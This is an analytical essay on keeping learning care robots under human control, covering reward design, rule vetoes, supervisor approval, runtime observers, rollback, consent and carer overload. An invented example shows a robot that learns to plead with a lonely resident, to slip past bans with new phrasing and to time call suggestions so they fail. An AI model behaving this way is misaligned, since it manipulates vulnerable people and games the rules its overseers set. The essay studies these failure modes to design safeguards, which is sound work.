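Personalising a few parameters changes individual numbers, such as the volume, the time of a reminder or the difficulty of a quiz. A carer can see and reset these numbers if the maker shows them on a settings page. If they are hidden, even a small change can mislead people. For example, if the robot moves a resident's quiz to the easiest level after a bad week without showing the level, her family may take her perfect scores as a sign that she is recovering.

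In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its estimate of how much that action is worth. As the estimates change, so do the robot's choices. An engineer can read the estimates in a small table, but hardly anyone can read them in a neural network, and a carer sees only what the robot does. Restoring an earlier copy of the estimates is easy, but the resident has already experienced the actions the robot tried while learning. The term "self-evolving behaviour" in European machinery law covers this sort of change.

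A language model with a growing memory is harder to classify, because its weights stay frozen while the text it receives keeps growing. Li, Schijve and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, used a simple form of this in an animal-like robot for children and parents. Their software passes the whole conversation so far to a ready-made language model so that its replies stay coherent. A commercial robot could save such material for years. Suppose a resident says once, in anger, that she never wants to hear about her son again. The robot stores the remark and avoids the subject for months, though nobody has changed a setting. Her family could delete the entry if they have access and can find it among thousands of others. But if the software has since written a summary that describes her as estranged from her family, deleting the remark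 would leave that description in place.

An update from the maker can change everything at once, including the model, the rules and even what the stop button does. The care home may see only a new version number, even though the maker knows what it has changed. The home can return to the old version only if the maker still supplies it. Somebody can test an update before it reaches residents, but a test on a robot with no stored notes may miss problems that arise when a new language model reads two years of notes written for the old one.

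### Drift without a malfunction

Learning can go wrong even when every part of the robot works. In an invented example, a robot keeps a lonely resident company. When the conversation flags, it either suggests that she call her daughter, asks her to reminisce, or says "please don't leave me". The maker uses minutes of conversation as the reward, because they are easy to measure and talking is supposed to be good for her.

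After each attempt, the software updates its estimate Q for the opening it used:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

Here r is the number of minutes she went on talking to the robot. After each trial, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest r. If the estimate starts at zero and r is always the same, it equals r × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) after n trials, which is about 65 percent of r after ten.

| Opening | Minutes earned (r) | Estimate after 1 trial | Estimate after 10 trials |
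|---|---|---|---|
| "Call your daughter" | 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Reminiscing | 9 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| "Please don't leave me" | 12 | 1.2 | 7.8 |

A robot that picks the opening with the highest estimate will now plead with the resident every time. It learned to do this in ten days, at three conversations a day. The fault log is empty, and the resident may praise the robot because she spends so much time with it. The suggestion to call her daughter scores badly because, when it works, she stops talking to the robot and picks up the phone.

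Suppose the care home now forbids the pleading phrase. Reminiscing has the highest remaining estimate, so the robot always reminisces and still never suggests the call. The home therefore adds a minimum share of one opening in five for the call. The average conversation then lasts 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for reminiscing alone. Regular suggestions to ring the daughter seem worth the loss of 1.4 minutes of talk with a machine.

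Both rules can fail. If the software can compose its own phrases, it may come up with "I get so lonely when you go". If that phrase led to 11 minutes of conversation each time, its estimate would overtake the current one for reminiscing after eight trials. The robot can also meet the minimum share with suggestions that are no use to the resident. If it learns separate estimates for different times of day, it may learn to suggest the call mostly when the daughter is at work and doesn't answer, because the resident then goes on talking to the robot.

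Correcting the reward is a more thorough remedy, but it does not take effect immediately. If the maker changes the software so that pleading earns nothing, its old estimate of 7.8 falls by only a tenth with each trial, and the robot would have to plead three more times before the estimate for reminiscing was higher. Whoever corrects the reward should therefore reset the estimate too.

### A closed list of actions

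The simplest way to limit learning is to list every action the robot may take and let it learn only which one to choose. Andriella, Torras and colleagues tried this at a memory clinic in Barcelona (*Introducing CARESSER*, 2022). Twenty-two patients with an average age of 74 completed the study, ten with mild cognitive impairment and twelve with mild dementia. They had to find five of fifteen numbered tokens on a board and put them in order, with help from a robot that had an arm and a screen for a face.

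The researchers derived seven levels of help from watching a therapist at work. At the lowest level, the robot only tells the patient that it is her turn. At the levels in between, it encourages her, reminds her of the rule, or points to the right row, area or token. At the highest level, it hands her the token.

Before the robot's first session, the therapist filled in a questionnaire about each patient's abilities and ran six sessions himself. The software used these data to build statistical models of the patient and the therapist, and simulated the exercise many times with them. It then inferred the therapist's apparent goals and calculated an initial policy for the robot, which assigned a level of help to each situation. A week later, the patient had six sessions with the robot. The policy stayed fixed during each session. Between sessions, the software calculated a new one, which gave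 less help if the patient was doing better than with the therapist and more if she was doing worse.

The therapist sat behind the patient and rated the robot's choices on a scale from 1 to 5. His average rating rose from 3.51 in the first session to 4.78 in the fifth and 4.77 in the sixth. Patients also needed fewer attempts with the robot (9.42 on average) than with the therapist (11.55). These results are encouraging, but they depend on one therapist, who both provided the examples and rated how well the robot had learned from them. All patients worked with him first, so practice may explain part of their improvement. The six robot sessions took place in one sitting of little more than an hour, which is too short to show how the policy would have changed over a year.

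The size of the problem matters more for control than the ratings do. The software distinguishes three stages of the exercise, four attempts and three possible last moves (correct, wrong or none in time), which makes 36 situations. With seven levels of help, there are 252 combinations, and a therapist could review them all in an afternoon and strike out any he finds unacceptable. But nobody could review every possible policy, because a policy assigns a level of help to each situation and there are 7³⁶ ways to do that, a 31-digit number. A closed list therefore lets people check each choice in advance, but not the overall pattern the choices will form.

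Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*, let a robot called Kiwi learn in children's homes with no professional in the room. Seventeen autistic children aged three to seven had Kiwi for an average of 41 days. Kiwi set maths games on a tablet and used reinforcement learning to learn which of five difficulty levels suited the child in each game. The reward equalled the level if the child made five mistakes or fewer and was negative if the child made more, so a game at level 4 earned either 4 or −4. A separate part of the software learned how much help to give after a mistake.

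Every game on the list was suitable for young children, but the search for the right level still had drawbacks. The difficulty setting needed more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, before it began to settle. Among the seven children with usable recordings, those who needed easier levels were less engaged, and the researchers suspect this was because they had to play too many hard games first. Andriella and colleagues avoided much of this trial and error by starting from the therapist's examples, but that requires a therapist with time to provide them.

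A closed list also fails when the right action is not on it. Andriella and colleagues point out that if a patient does far better than expected, their robot can only reduce its help to the minimum. It cannot make the exercise harder, so the patient stays bored.

### Rules that veto a learned choice

A rule layer is separate software that sits between the learned part of the robot and its voice or motors. The learned part proposes an action, and the layer checks it against written rules before the robot carries it out. If the action breaks a rule, the layer blocks it and asks for another. If none is acceptable, the robot does something fixed and harmless, such as calling a carer. Ramnauth and colleagues express the veto in a formula, which in simplified notation reads:

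π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · 1[a is permitted in s]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learned part chooses action a in situation s. The last factor is 1 if the rules permit the action and 0 if they don't. Suppose the learned part of the lonely resident's robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to pleading, 0.3 to reminiscing and 0.1 to suggesting the call. The veto removes the pleading, and the other two probabilities rise proportionally, to 0.75 and 0.25.

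The studies in Barcelona and in the children's homes both combined learning with fixed rules. When a child made more than five mistakes, Kiwi moved on to something else, regardless of what it had learned. The robot in Barcelona moved the correct token itself after a set number of mistakes, and it stopped its arm whenever a patient picked up a token.

A veto blocks only what its designers anticipated, so the robot in the example could get around the ban with a new phrase. The veto also doesn't change what the robot has learned. The estimate for "please don't leave me" is still 7.8, so if an update disables the rule layer for a day, the robot starts pleading again at once. Deleting the estimate as well as forbidding the phrase would be safer.

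Rules may also conflict. A rule against interrupting people is sensible in ordinary conversation, but Ramnauth and colleagues describe a school robot that sometimes had to interrupt distressed children to calm them. In a care home, the same rule could keep a robot silent while a confused resident talks about going home and walks towards the exit. Someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes precedence.

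### Approval by a professional

A care home can have a professional approve each of the robot's actions, which avoids having to foresee every bad choice. The robot proposes an action, the professional accepts, corrects or rejects it, and the robot learns from the decision. Ideally, its proposals improve until it needs little correction.

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues took up this idea in 2019 in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, which describes balancing robot autonomy and human control as a core challenge for social robotics. Their method, SPARC, gives an expert full control over the robot while it learns. According to Andriella and colleagues, the study had 75 participants, and the robot learned to give children adaptive help and affected what they learned. Senft's 2018 doctoral thesis on the same approach, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human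 Supervision*, reports that a taught robot in an educational game behaved much like one fully controlled by a person, with similar educational results. Both robots improved measures of the children's play by 10 to 30 percent compared with a passive robot.

So a robot can learn a supervisor's way of helping without anyone writing it down as rules, but it is less clear that this saves the supervisor work. Andriella and colleagues note that the study with 75 participants did not prove that the expert's workload fell. They also describe a nine-week trial in which Winkle and colleagues extended SPARC. The robot in that trial learned what to do but not when to offer help, and timing matters a great deal to someone easily flustered.

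Approval also depends on the professional paying attention. A robot that makes one proposal every two minutes during a three-hour morning requires 90 decisions, and by the eightieth the supervisor may be accepting proposals by habit. The therapist in Barcelona showed signs of fatigue and boredom after about two hours of running the exercise himself. His decisions might have changed as he tired, and the robot would have learned from those decisions too. Even an alert supervisor can miss drift, because each proposal to reminisce looks harmless, and only a count of proposals over several weeks would show that the robot never suggests the call.

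Approving types of action takes less effort than approving each action. In the pilot by Li and colleagues, researchers watched a parent and child build a Lego model under time pressure. When they saw signs of stress, they triggered one of five interventions, such as a breathing exercise. A language model then composed the sentences, and the software switched the model off between interventions. In this arrangement, called supervised autonomy, a person sets the goal and the robot works towards it. This prevents the robot from starting a conversation at the wrong moment, but nobody approves the wording in advance. The pilot included only two families, too few to show how often the wording would cause trouble.

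### Monitoring while the robot runs

A robot could also monitor itself and intervene before it does harm. DREAM, a five-year European-funded project that began in 2014, developed robot-assisted therapy for autistic children. It planned a component that would check the robot's decisions and block any that might distress or harm a child, but the researchers judged the technology too immature and did not build the component. DREAM's *D6.5 Self-monitoring sub-system* (2019) is instead a white paper on what such a system would need.

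They list many gaps in the technology. The robot would have to recognise emotions, but the available software had learned from people acting them out. It would have to understand speech, but speech recognition worked badly with young children. It would also have to predict how its actions affect a person over time. This is difficult in exposure therapy for phobias, for example, because the patient has to endure some anxiety to get better, so a monitor that blocked everything distressing would stop the treatment.

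Seven years later, Ramnauth and colleagues describe a system that does part of this job without requiring the robot to reason about ethics. A separate program, the observer, measures certain features of each proposed utterance and of the conversation so far, and compares them with written rules. One rule in their example requires a reply to be sufficiently empathetic if the user is frustrated. The observer estimates the user's frustration at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high enough for the rule to apply. The proposed reply scores 0.21 for empathy, 0.29 below the required 0.50, so the observer rejects it and sends the language model the reason, and the model generates another reply. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by only 0.03, so it passes if the tolerance set for that rule is 0.05 but not if it is 0.01. After a limited number of failed attempts, the robot can use a prepared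 response.

Because the observer uses the history, it can catch patterns that a check of single sentences would miss, such as replies that grow longer or a robot that keeps prompting someone who has stopped answering. In the example of the lonely resident, it could count the days since the robot last suggested a call.

The researchers have used the observer in three settings. In the first, it kept a robot's small talk from turning into advice and information, which instructions alone had failed to do. In the second, a robot practised small talk with autistic adults in their homes for several weeks. The most important safety measure there was often to do nothing, so the robot skipped a session if a camera detected several people and the sound suggested a conversation. In the third, a robot spent a month in a primary school's room for distressed children. One observer supervised the wording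 within each activity, and another decided whether the robot should switch activities or stay silent.

Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that these are demonstrations rather than proof, and they do not claim that the observer is better than other safeguards. They say its main weakness is that it can fail silently. If the software does not recognise that someone is upset, the rule about upset people never takes effect, and nothing in the log looks wrong.

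This weakness is probably worse in elderly care. Andriella and colleagues left emotion recognition out of their robot, partly because most of this software works poorly with older faces, which are scarce in its training data. Their patients also expressed feelings more through posture and remarks than through their faces. Someone with Parkinson's disease may show hardly any facial expression. A home that relies on an observer would have to test it with its own residents, including those whose emotions are hardest to recognise.

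Checking also takes time. In small talk, people sometimes took the delay for a thoughtful pause, but a distressed person may feel ignored. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that future observers could adjust their rules in response to users' corrections. But the safeguard itself would then be learning, so someone would have to monitor it for drift too.

### Versions and rollback

If other measures fail, it should be possible to return the robot to an earlier state. For this, the software has to save dated copies of everything that affects the robot's behaviour, which means the model, the learned estimates, the memory, the settings and the rules. A technician can then compare the copies and restore the last good one. Copying only the model would not help if a bad habit came from the robot's memory.

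Staff can use rollback only once somebody notices the problem, which may take months if the drift is slow. Rollback also discards useful changes along with harmful ones. Suppose a resident's husband died in June, and in August the home restores the copy from May to stop the pleading. The robot may then ask her how he is. To prevent this, the software must let staff restore the earlier learned estimates while keeping the current memory, or at least review the memory entries one by one.

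Restoring an earlier version of the robot also doesn't remove the cause of the problem. If all estimates are reset to zero but the robot is still rewarded for minutes of conversation, another ten trials of each opening will produce the same values. Nor does a reset undo the robot's effect on the resident. If she has stopped calling her daughter because the robot seemed to need her, restoring a file will not make her start again.

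### The case against learning in use

A stricter answer is that robots for vulnerable people should not learn in use at all. Their software would stay fixed unless people changed the settings or installed a new version that had been tested. The argument has four premises, some with much stronger evidence than others.

Its starting point is that a robot that learns during use will behave in ways that nobody assessed before delivery. This is true almost by definition, but how much it matters depends on the range of possible behaviour. In Barcelona, a therapist could have assessed all 252 combinations of situation and help beforehand. Only the pattern of choices was new. With a language model that draws on years of stored conversation, nobody knows the individual sentences or the pattern in advance.

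The argument then assumes that some of the new behaviour will do harm. One reason to expect this is that the reward may differ from what is good for the person, as in the invented example. Another is that learning by trial and error involves errors. Kiwi's many games at the wrong level are some evidence of the second problem, although the harm was mild and the researchers' explanation is a guess. None of these studies documents a care robot that learned to manipulate someone, but this is only slightly reassuring because the studies were short or used rewards that had little to do with keeping people talking.

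The third premise is that neither vulnerable users nor the people around them will reliably notice the change and object. Some evidence weighs against the strong form of this claim. The patients in Barcelona could say how demanding they found the exercise, and they rated the mental effort higher with the robot than with the therapist (6.27 compared with 5.15 out of 10). But the study included only people who scored above 18 out of 30 on a common test of mental ability, so it leaves out those with severe dementia, for whom the premise is most plausible. One therapist's fatigue after two hours is weak evidence that the people around users may not reliably notice and object either.

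Finally, the argument works only if the robot can do its job without learning in use. People tend to leave this premise unstated, but without it the argument would also apply to new care workers, who learn on the residents and make mistakes with them. Nobody concludes that care workers should stop learning. The difference must be that residents need people who learn but could manage with a robot that doesn't.

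Supporters of learning in use dispute this last premise. They argue that people in care differ from one another and change over time, that a robot which treats them all alike will bore some and overwhelm others, and that staff have no time to adjust every robot by hand. Their claim that people differ and change is well supported. In the study with Kiwi, differences between the children accounted for 91 percent of the variation in engagement. In Barcelona, some patients with greater impairment managed harder exercises than others because of their education, so diagnosis alone would have been a poor guide. People with dementia also undoubtedly change over time.

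None of this shows that the robot itself has to learn. The staff in Barcelona noticed that the robot usually spoke too fast for the patients. Its speed could not be changed, but an ordinary speed setting would have solved the problem. A robot can also adapt by fixed rules. Clabaugh and colleagues describe a month-long study by Scassellati and colleagues with autistic children, in which the robot adjusted the difficulty according to past performance and fixed thresholds. The children's attention skills improved. Such a robot responds to each child, but its rules stay the same, so someone can test them before the robot is delivered.

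The evidence that learning robots outperform robots that don't learn is mixed. Andriella and colleagues compared their learning robot with a human therapist, not with the same robot running on its initial policy. Clabaugh and colleagues had no control group. All the children they tested at the end had improved in maths, whether or not the robot had managed to adapt to them, so it is doubtful that the adaptation caused the improvement. Clabaugh and colleagues also cite an earlier system by Castellano and colleagues, which learned from a 15-minute interaction and adapted no better than a robot that chose its empathetic responses at random. However, Andriella and colleagues cite a study by Leyzberg and colleagues in which first-graders learned more from personalised robot lessons than from standard ones. This supports personalisation, but it does not show whether the robot has to keep changing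 its own policy to provide it.

On this evidence, the case against letting a robot learn in use is strong when it learns from how long people talk to it or how attached they seem, composes its own sentences, and works with people who cannot easily object. The case is much weaker when the robot chooses among a few kinds of help, any of which a professional would accept. Even then, a home can require that the robot's behaviour change only between sessions, as it did in Barcelona. The robot still gathers data during sessions, and a therapist can review the proposed policy before it takes effect. This makes adaptation slower, which hardly matters for a preferred hint level but could matter for a resident whose condition changes within days. A carer should be able to change the setting for that resident by hand at once.

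A fairly simple trial could test the disputed premise. All the robots would start with the same policy, half would keep learning, and researchers would follow the residents for at least several months. The researchers would have to measure more than engagement, such as whether residents still ring their families, because a robot that learns to monopolise residents' attention would score very well on engagement.

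## Who exercises control when the user is vulnerable

A learning robot stays under control only if somebody notices what it is doing, judges whether that is acceptable and acts on the judgement. A healthy adult with a robot at home can usually do all of this alone. In care, several people often share these tasks and may disagree, and the person closest to the robot may be the least able to object to it.

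### Vulnerability depends on the situation

People often call whole groups vulnerable, such as the very old or the very young. The law mostly does the same and treats vulnerability as a status that a person either has or lacks, according to *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), a study of consent to social robots from a largely Canadian legal perspective. The study draws on DiPaola and Calo, who argue that vulnerability changes with circumstances and that a product's design can increase it.

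For questions of control, a person is vulnerable to a robot if it could harm her and she cannot easily notice the harm, object to it or stop it. Vulnerability therefore depends on the task and the room as well as on the person.

*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) divides a user's autonomy into four overlapping parts: independence (being able to do something oneself), choice, control over one's surroundings, and identity (a person's goals and values). These parts help to show how much three people's situations can differ.

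A bedridden man with a clear mind can weigh up every choice the robot gives him, so he hardly needs protection from his own decisions. But if the robot stands two metres from his bed, he cannot reach its stop switch, and if its microphone also fails to pick up his hoarse voice, he cannot stop it. A second switch on the bed would solve most of this problem. Wilson describes a project in which designers, some of them visually impaired, planned a robot to guide blind people. They rejected the idea that it should approach anyone who seemed to need help, because they wanted to decide for themselves whether and when to be helped.

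A woman with dementia who walks well can reach the robot's switch at any time, but she may not connect it with the robot, or may forget by the afternoon what she decided in the morning. She can still judge whether she enjoys the robot's company right now. She needs no protection when it offers to play a song, but probably needs a good deal when it asks to send recordings of her to her family.

Autistic children differ so much from one another that carers can learn little about a particular child's needs from the diagnosis alone. Berzuk and colleagues discuss an experiment by Shamsuddin and colleagues in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with a Nao robot. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than in the classroom and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The experiment covered only one child in one short session, but the experimenters mentioned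 the risk that a child might become permanently attached to a robot and prefer it to people. Such a child may never want to press stop. He may also tell the robot secrets without understanding that adults can listen to them later. His parents decide for him, and he should gain more of a say as he grows up. Whoever decides for the woman with dementia should take into account the decisions she made for herself over decades.

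A resident can also become more vulnerable as she uses the robot. If she sees less of her friends because she spends her evenings with it, losing it will hurt her more after a year than after a week. A care home that assesses her only on the day the robot arrives will miss this.

### Five possible holders of control

The user, a relative, a carer, the care provider and the maker can each control part of what a robot does. The table is approximate because the details depend on the robot and the home.

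| Holder | What they can notice | What they are well placed to decide | What they can do in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | How the robot treats them, moment by moment | Whether they want it now | Stop it at once, if they can reach and understand the switch |
| Relative | Changes in the person's mood and habits over weeks | What the person would have wanted, if she can no longer say | Little, unless they are in the room or have remote access |
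| Carer | The robot and the user during visits, and any alerts | Whether the robot is safe and useful today | Stop or redirect it when nearby |
| Care provider | Complaints, logs and patterns across many residents | Which functions to allow and how many staff to assign | Change the rules within days |
| Maker | The software, and faults reported from many homes | What the robot is able to learn and say | Supply an update, often only after days or weeks |

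The robot's maker understands the software but has never met the resident. Her daughter, who knows her well, cannot tell whether the robot learned a behaviour or was set to do it. Gradual changes in its behaviour are especially easy to miss. The resident may not notice them even though she takes part in every conversation, and the provider could find them only if someone has the job of reading the logs.

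It makes sense to let more people stop the robot than extend what it may do. Anyone in the room should be able to stop it, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Adding a function, or letting the robot store more about a resident, should require agreement from her or from someone entitled to speak for her.

Research offers little guidance on this division because care staff seldom operate the robots in published trials. In *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, Maure and Bruno (2025) systematically reviewed 70 studies from 13 conferences between January 2019 and July 2023. They recorded whether a person or the robot's own system handled each kind of sensing and action. The robot handled all of them in 68.6 percent of the studies. The share is probably lower across the field, because the review's search terms included "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence".

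A person at least partly controlled the robot in the remaining 22 studies. Researchers did so in nine, users in eight, and professionals such as therapists or hotel staff in only five. Users knew how much a person was controlling the robot in ten studies, the eight in which they controlled it themselves and two in which the operator's face appeared on a screen. When a researcher was in control, users apparently never knew. An experiment may need this secrecy, but a care home that copied it would leave residents unaware that somebody was listening and choosing the robot's answers.

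The review also contains little evidence about frail people over long periods. Only 11.4 percent of the studies included anyone over 65, more than two thirds consisted of a single session, and none lasted longer than a year. Its categories don't show who could have intervened, because Maure and Bruno count a robot as fully autonomous even if a person could have taken over. Some robots in this group may therefore have been much easier to control than others.

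### What people in one nursing home wanted

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 people connected with a nursing home (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. In the interviews, participants discussed each of the robot's tasks and then chose the three most important values for it from 14 cards. Two focus groups followed, and the residents' group saw a real robot demonstrate possible interactions.

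All groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go to therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her first. The staff also wanted to know about a refusal so that they could step in. One therapist said that the staff always try to motivate residents at least twice. If the robot tries as well, a resident who has already made up her mind may have to say no three or four times. A limit on the combined attempts of staff and robot would protect her better than a limit for the robot alone.

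Opinions differed more about the way back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. One did not want to tell a robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. Caregivers worried that some residents could not judge the danger, and one said that safety comes first in such cases. Putting safety first is reasonable for a resident who gets lost, but a home-wide rule against returning alone would also restrict residents who can manage it.

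Staff also wanted the robot to pass on information about residents' physical and mental condition, but one resident was counting on it to keep whatever he told it private. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff were watching them through the robot. Better information helps carers intervene, but here it reduces residents' control over what others know about them.

These results come from one home and only five residents, and most of the questions were about a robot that nobody there had lived with. A member of staff also attended the residents' focus group, which may have made it harder for residents to criticise how staff treat them.

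### When protection takes control away from the user

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with diagnosed cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). They interviewed 31 of them directly. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, seven doctors and seven relatives answered instead. The participants had used generative AI apps and chat programs for health questions, memory training or company. The study didn't involve robots, but a talking robot could easily contain the same software and safeguards.

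The researchers found five kinds of safeguard. Some programs restricted their own answers, for example by referring every symptom to a doctor. Some brought in a relative or doctor before the user could act. Others asked questions to keep the user thinking, limited long or intimate conversations, or displayed warnings and privacy settings that a relative often managed.

Almost all the participants with mild impairment had problems with these safeguards. When one man tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required confirmation from his family, including a scan of a second person's face. He later said this kind of care suffocated him. Another man, whose program repeatedly prompted him to consult his family, objected, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman complained that tasks she could have done alone now took many steps and other people's help.

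Some participants welcomed the limits. A man with moderate impairment said that so little information would once have made him angry, but that the amount now suited him. Warnings could also have mixed effects. One woman stopped what she was doing when she received a message to contact her family, though she did not fully understand why. The warning may have kept her safe, but it did not make her better able to decide the next time.

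There were few complaints about the safeguards among people with severe impairment, but Meng and colleagues caution against taking this as approval. These people used the programs less and expected less of them, and their carers often pressed the buttons for them. Some may also have been unable to recognise or express what bothered them. One caregiver reported that a woman did whatever she was told. The reports on this group came from doctors and relatives, and many of the safeguards give these same people more power.

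The interviews show that a family check on something as harmless as a reminder time can leave people with less control over their own day. They cannot show whether the safeguards prevented any accidents, because the researchers did not compare the safeguards with anything else. A care home could preserve residents' control by matching the safeguard to the task. A resident could set the volume and choose the topics herself, while a change to her medication reminders would need a second person to check it.

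Meng and colleagues want such systems to adapt as the impairment changes. This could go badly wrong if a self-learning robot made the adjustment alone. If a resident gave muddled answers for a week because of an infection, the robot might treat them as a sign of decline and start asking her daughter to confirm everything. The robot could report the muddled answers, but a person who knows the resident should decide whether to restrict her choices, and should check later whether the restriction is still necessary.

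### When the holders of control disagree

Suppose a resident is talking to her robot at ten in the evening and wants it to stay, but the carer wants to switch it off. If the robot is blocking the way to the bathroom or frightening the woman in the next bed, the carer can stop it at once. If the carer merely thinks it is bedtime, she has no more right to switch it off than to turn off the resident's television. In an intermediate case, the resident has slept badly ever since the robot arrived. The carer then has a good reason to talk to her and perhaps agree on a time, but not to overrule her on the spot.

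The resident's wish becomes harder to interpret if the robot has learned to prolong conversations. One woman in the study by Meng and colleagues said she sometimes kept talking to her program and did not want to stop, because it felt like company. Staff should not dismiss such a wish just because software has influenced it, since friends and advertising influence people's wishes too. They should have the maker check what the robot is rewarded for, and then see whether the resident still wants it to stay once it no longer tries to keep her talking.

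In another invented case, a son who lives 200 kilometres away uses an app to switch off his mother's night-time conversations with her robot because he thinks she needs more sleep. She is lucid and enjoys talking at night. Being her son does not entitle him to decide when she may talk. He does have a say over information about himself, so he can ask the maker or the home to keep his divorce out of the robot's memory. All three relatives in the study by Zhong and Schmiedel disliked the idea of giving the robot access to family information.

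If she can no longer decide and her son is authorised to act for her, he should consider what she would want, which may differ from what would make him worry less. Whether or not she can still decide, she should be able to find out who made the change. Otherwise she may conclude that the robot has lost interest in her. The robot could tell her that her son has changed a setting, and the log should record the change so that staff can reverse it if she objects.

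### Consent before and after capacity is lost

A third conflict arises when a person agreed to a robot but has since lost the ability to decide. In the declaration published by Universität Potsdam, the citizens insist that people must decide for themselves about robots in their care. In demand 6, they want people to be able to record their wishes in a legally secure form, for instance in an advance directive, a document that states which treatment someone wants if she later becomes unable to decide. People should be able to accept robots for some purposes and reject them for others, such as care that involves close physical contact. The citizens want the legislator to propose suitable forms, and they mention the organ donor card as a good model.

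Such a document is harder to write when the robot learns. Someone who signs it in 2026 does not know what robots will be able to do in 2034, and even a robot she has met may behave differently by then. She would therefore do better to name functions than products. She could agree to music and games, for example, but refuse to let a robot store her conversations. After a major update, whoever represents her should check whether her consent still covers the robot. The citizens also want carers to find out regularly what people want, which would reveal a change of mind while the person can still explain it.

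If a man agreed to a robot in a written directive but now turns away and shouts whenever it comes in, his current refusal should take priority. The directive permits the robot but does not oblige him to put up with it, and a carer can offer him other company.

The reverse case is harder. Suppose he rejected all robots in his directive, but now he smiles whenever he strokes the robot seal in the lounge. The argument for following the directive is that he wrote it for a time when he could no longer defend his views, and he may have feared just this kind of pleasure, based on the belief that the seal is alive. The argument for letting him keep the seal is that he feels no humiliation and would lose something he enjoys every day. His reasons for rejecting robots may settle the matter. If he wrote that he never wanted a machine to deceive him, the home should respect that. If he was only worried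 about machines that talk and record, he may not have meant to reject a seal that does neither. If he gave no reasons, people who knew him have to judge, and they can easily get it wrong.

Demand 9 requires supervision where a person might not recognise a humanlike robot as a robot, and an advance directive in favour of robots does not entirely remove this protection. Even with such a directive, staff may use the robot only if the carer concludes, in her professional judgement, that it has no negative effects on the person. Leaving the final decision to the carer is sensible because she can see how the person reacts now, but she also benefits if the robot keeps a restless resident occupied. A second opinion from a colleague or relative would help in doubtful cases.

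Under Demand 7, everyone has a right to good care whether or not they agree to social robots, and nobody may be forced to accept them. Staffing decisions are likely to make this demand hard to meet. If a home replaces its evening activities with robots, a resident who refuses them will sit alone. Nobody has forced her to accept the robots, but she is worse off for refusing. To meet the demand, a provider would have to keep some human company available for residents who refuse, and subtract the cost of this from the robots' savings.

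Berzuk and colleagues see a more basic weakness in consent. Valid consent, they argue, requires people to receive information, take it in and decide freely, and social robots interfere with all three. Social robots work by prompting people to respond to them as if they were alive. People can know that a robot feels nothing and still find it hard to disappoint it. As evidence, Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot urged participants to continue a tedious task whenever they tried to stop. Almost half obeyed, although they knew they could leave at any time. In another experiment, people followed a robot that took a wrong turn during an evacuation.

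Parents also usually have to accept or reject the maker's contract as a whole. If they believe their child needs the robot, they may agree to terms they dislike. Their consent then shows that they want the help, but not that they accept every way the robot collects data or influences the child.

The argument leaves room for consent to have some value. Salespeople and charming relatives also influence people who know what is going on, and nobody concludes that their agreement is worthless. Some of the experiments were also staged to produce a strong effect. Still, Berzuk and colleagues conclude that information alone is not enough, and that designers should reduce the gap between what a robot appears to be and what it can do. For example, a robot that closes its eyes should not go on watching through a camera somewhere else. A signature on the day of delivery is also weak evidence of what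 a resident wants months later, especially if the robot has been learning how to please her. She needs an easy way to withdraw on any day, and someone other than the robot should ask her whether she wants to.

### Whether carers can oversee the robot

Much of this protection relies on carers, so it matters whether they can provide it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or its effects. She needs access to relevant knowledge about the system and the situation. She needs enough self-control to decide sensibly and carry out her decision, which is difficult if she is exhausted. Finally, her intentions must fit the role, so she must be trying to prevent harm rather than just finish her shift.

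A carer who meets these conditions in the afternoon may not meet them at night. Suppose one carer is on night duty with ten robots, each of which raises six alerts an hour. She needs 30 seconds to read and judge each of the 60 alerts, and one in twenty requires an eight-minute visit. Each hour, reading takes 30 minutes and the three visits take 24, which leaves six minutes for everything else, including residents who have rung for help. About eight new alerts arrive during each visit.

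The caregiver formally has a stop button and full information, but she would receive 480 alerts over an eight-hour shift. She will start to dismiss them unread, and then she will not know when to press the button. It would be unfair to blame her for overlooking an alert, and training would not help much because she would still lack the time to read them all.

The home could filter the alerts. If only ten an hour got through, including the three that matter, reading and visits would take 29 minutes. But if the filter removed one of those three, a resident would go without help once an hour, so someone would have to test the filter on real nights. It may be simpler to run fewer robots, because most residents are asleep at three in the morning and do not need one. With three robots in use and seven at their charging stations, the carer would receive 18 alerts an hour and spend about 16 minutes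 on them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because the presence of a human suggests that somebody will catch the errors. The agency or vendor that chose the system can then shift responsibility to the person overseeing it, who is in much the same position as the night carer.

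One good reply is that Green was writing about government algorithms, such as those that help predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official cannot see at the time of the decision that a prediction is wrong. A carer who finds a resident in tears beside a talking robot can tell that she should stop the robot without understanding its software or predicting anything. This reply works for visible, immediate harm but not for slow drift, such as when a robot gradually displaces a resident's phone calls to her family.

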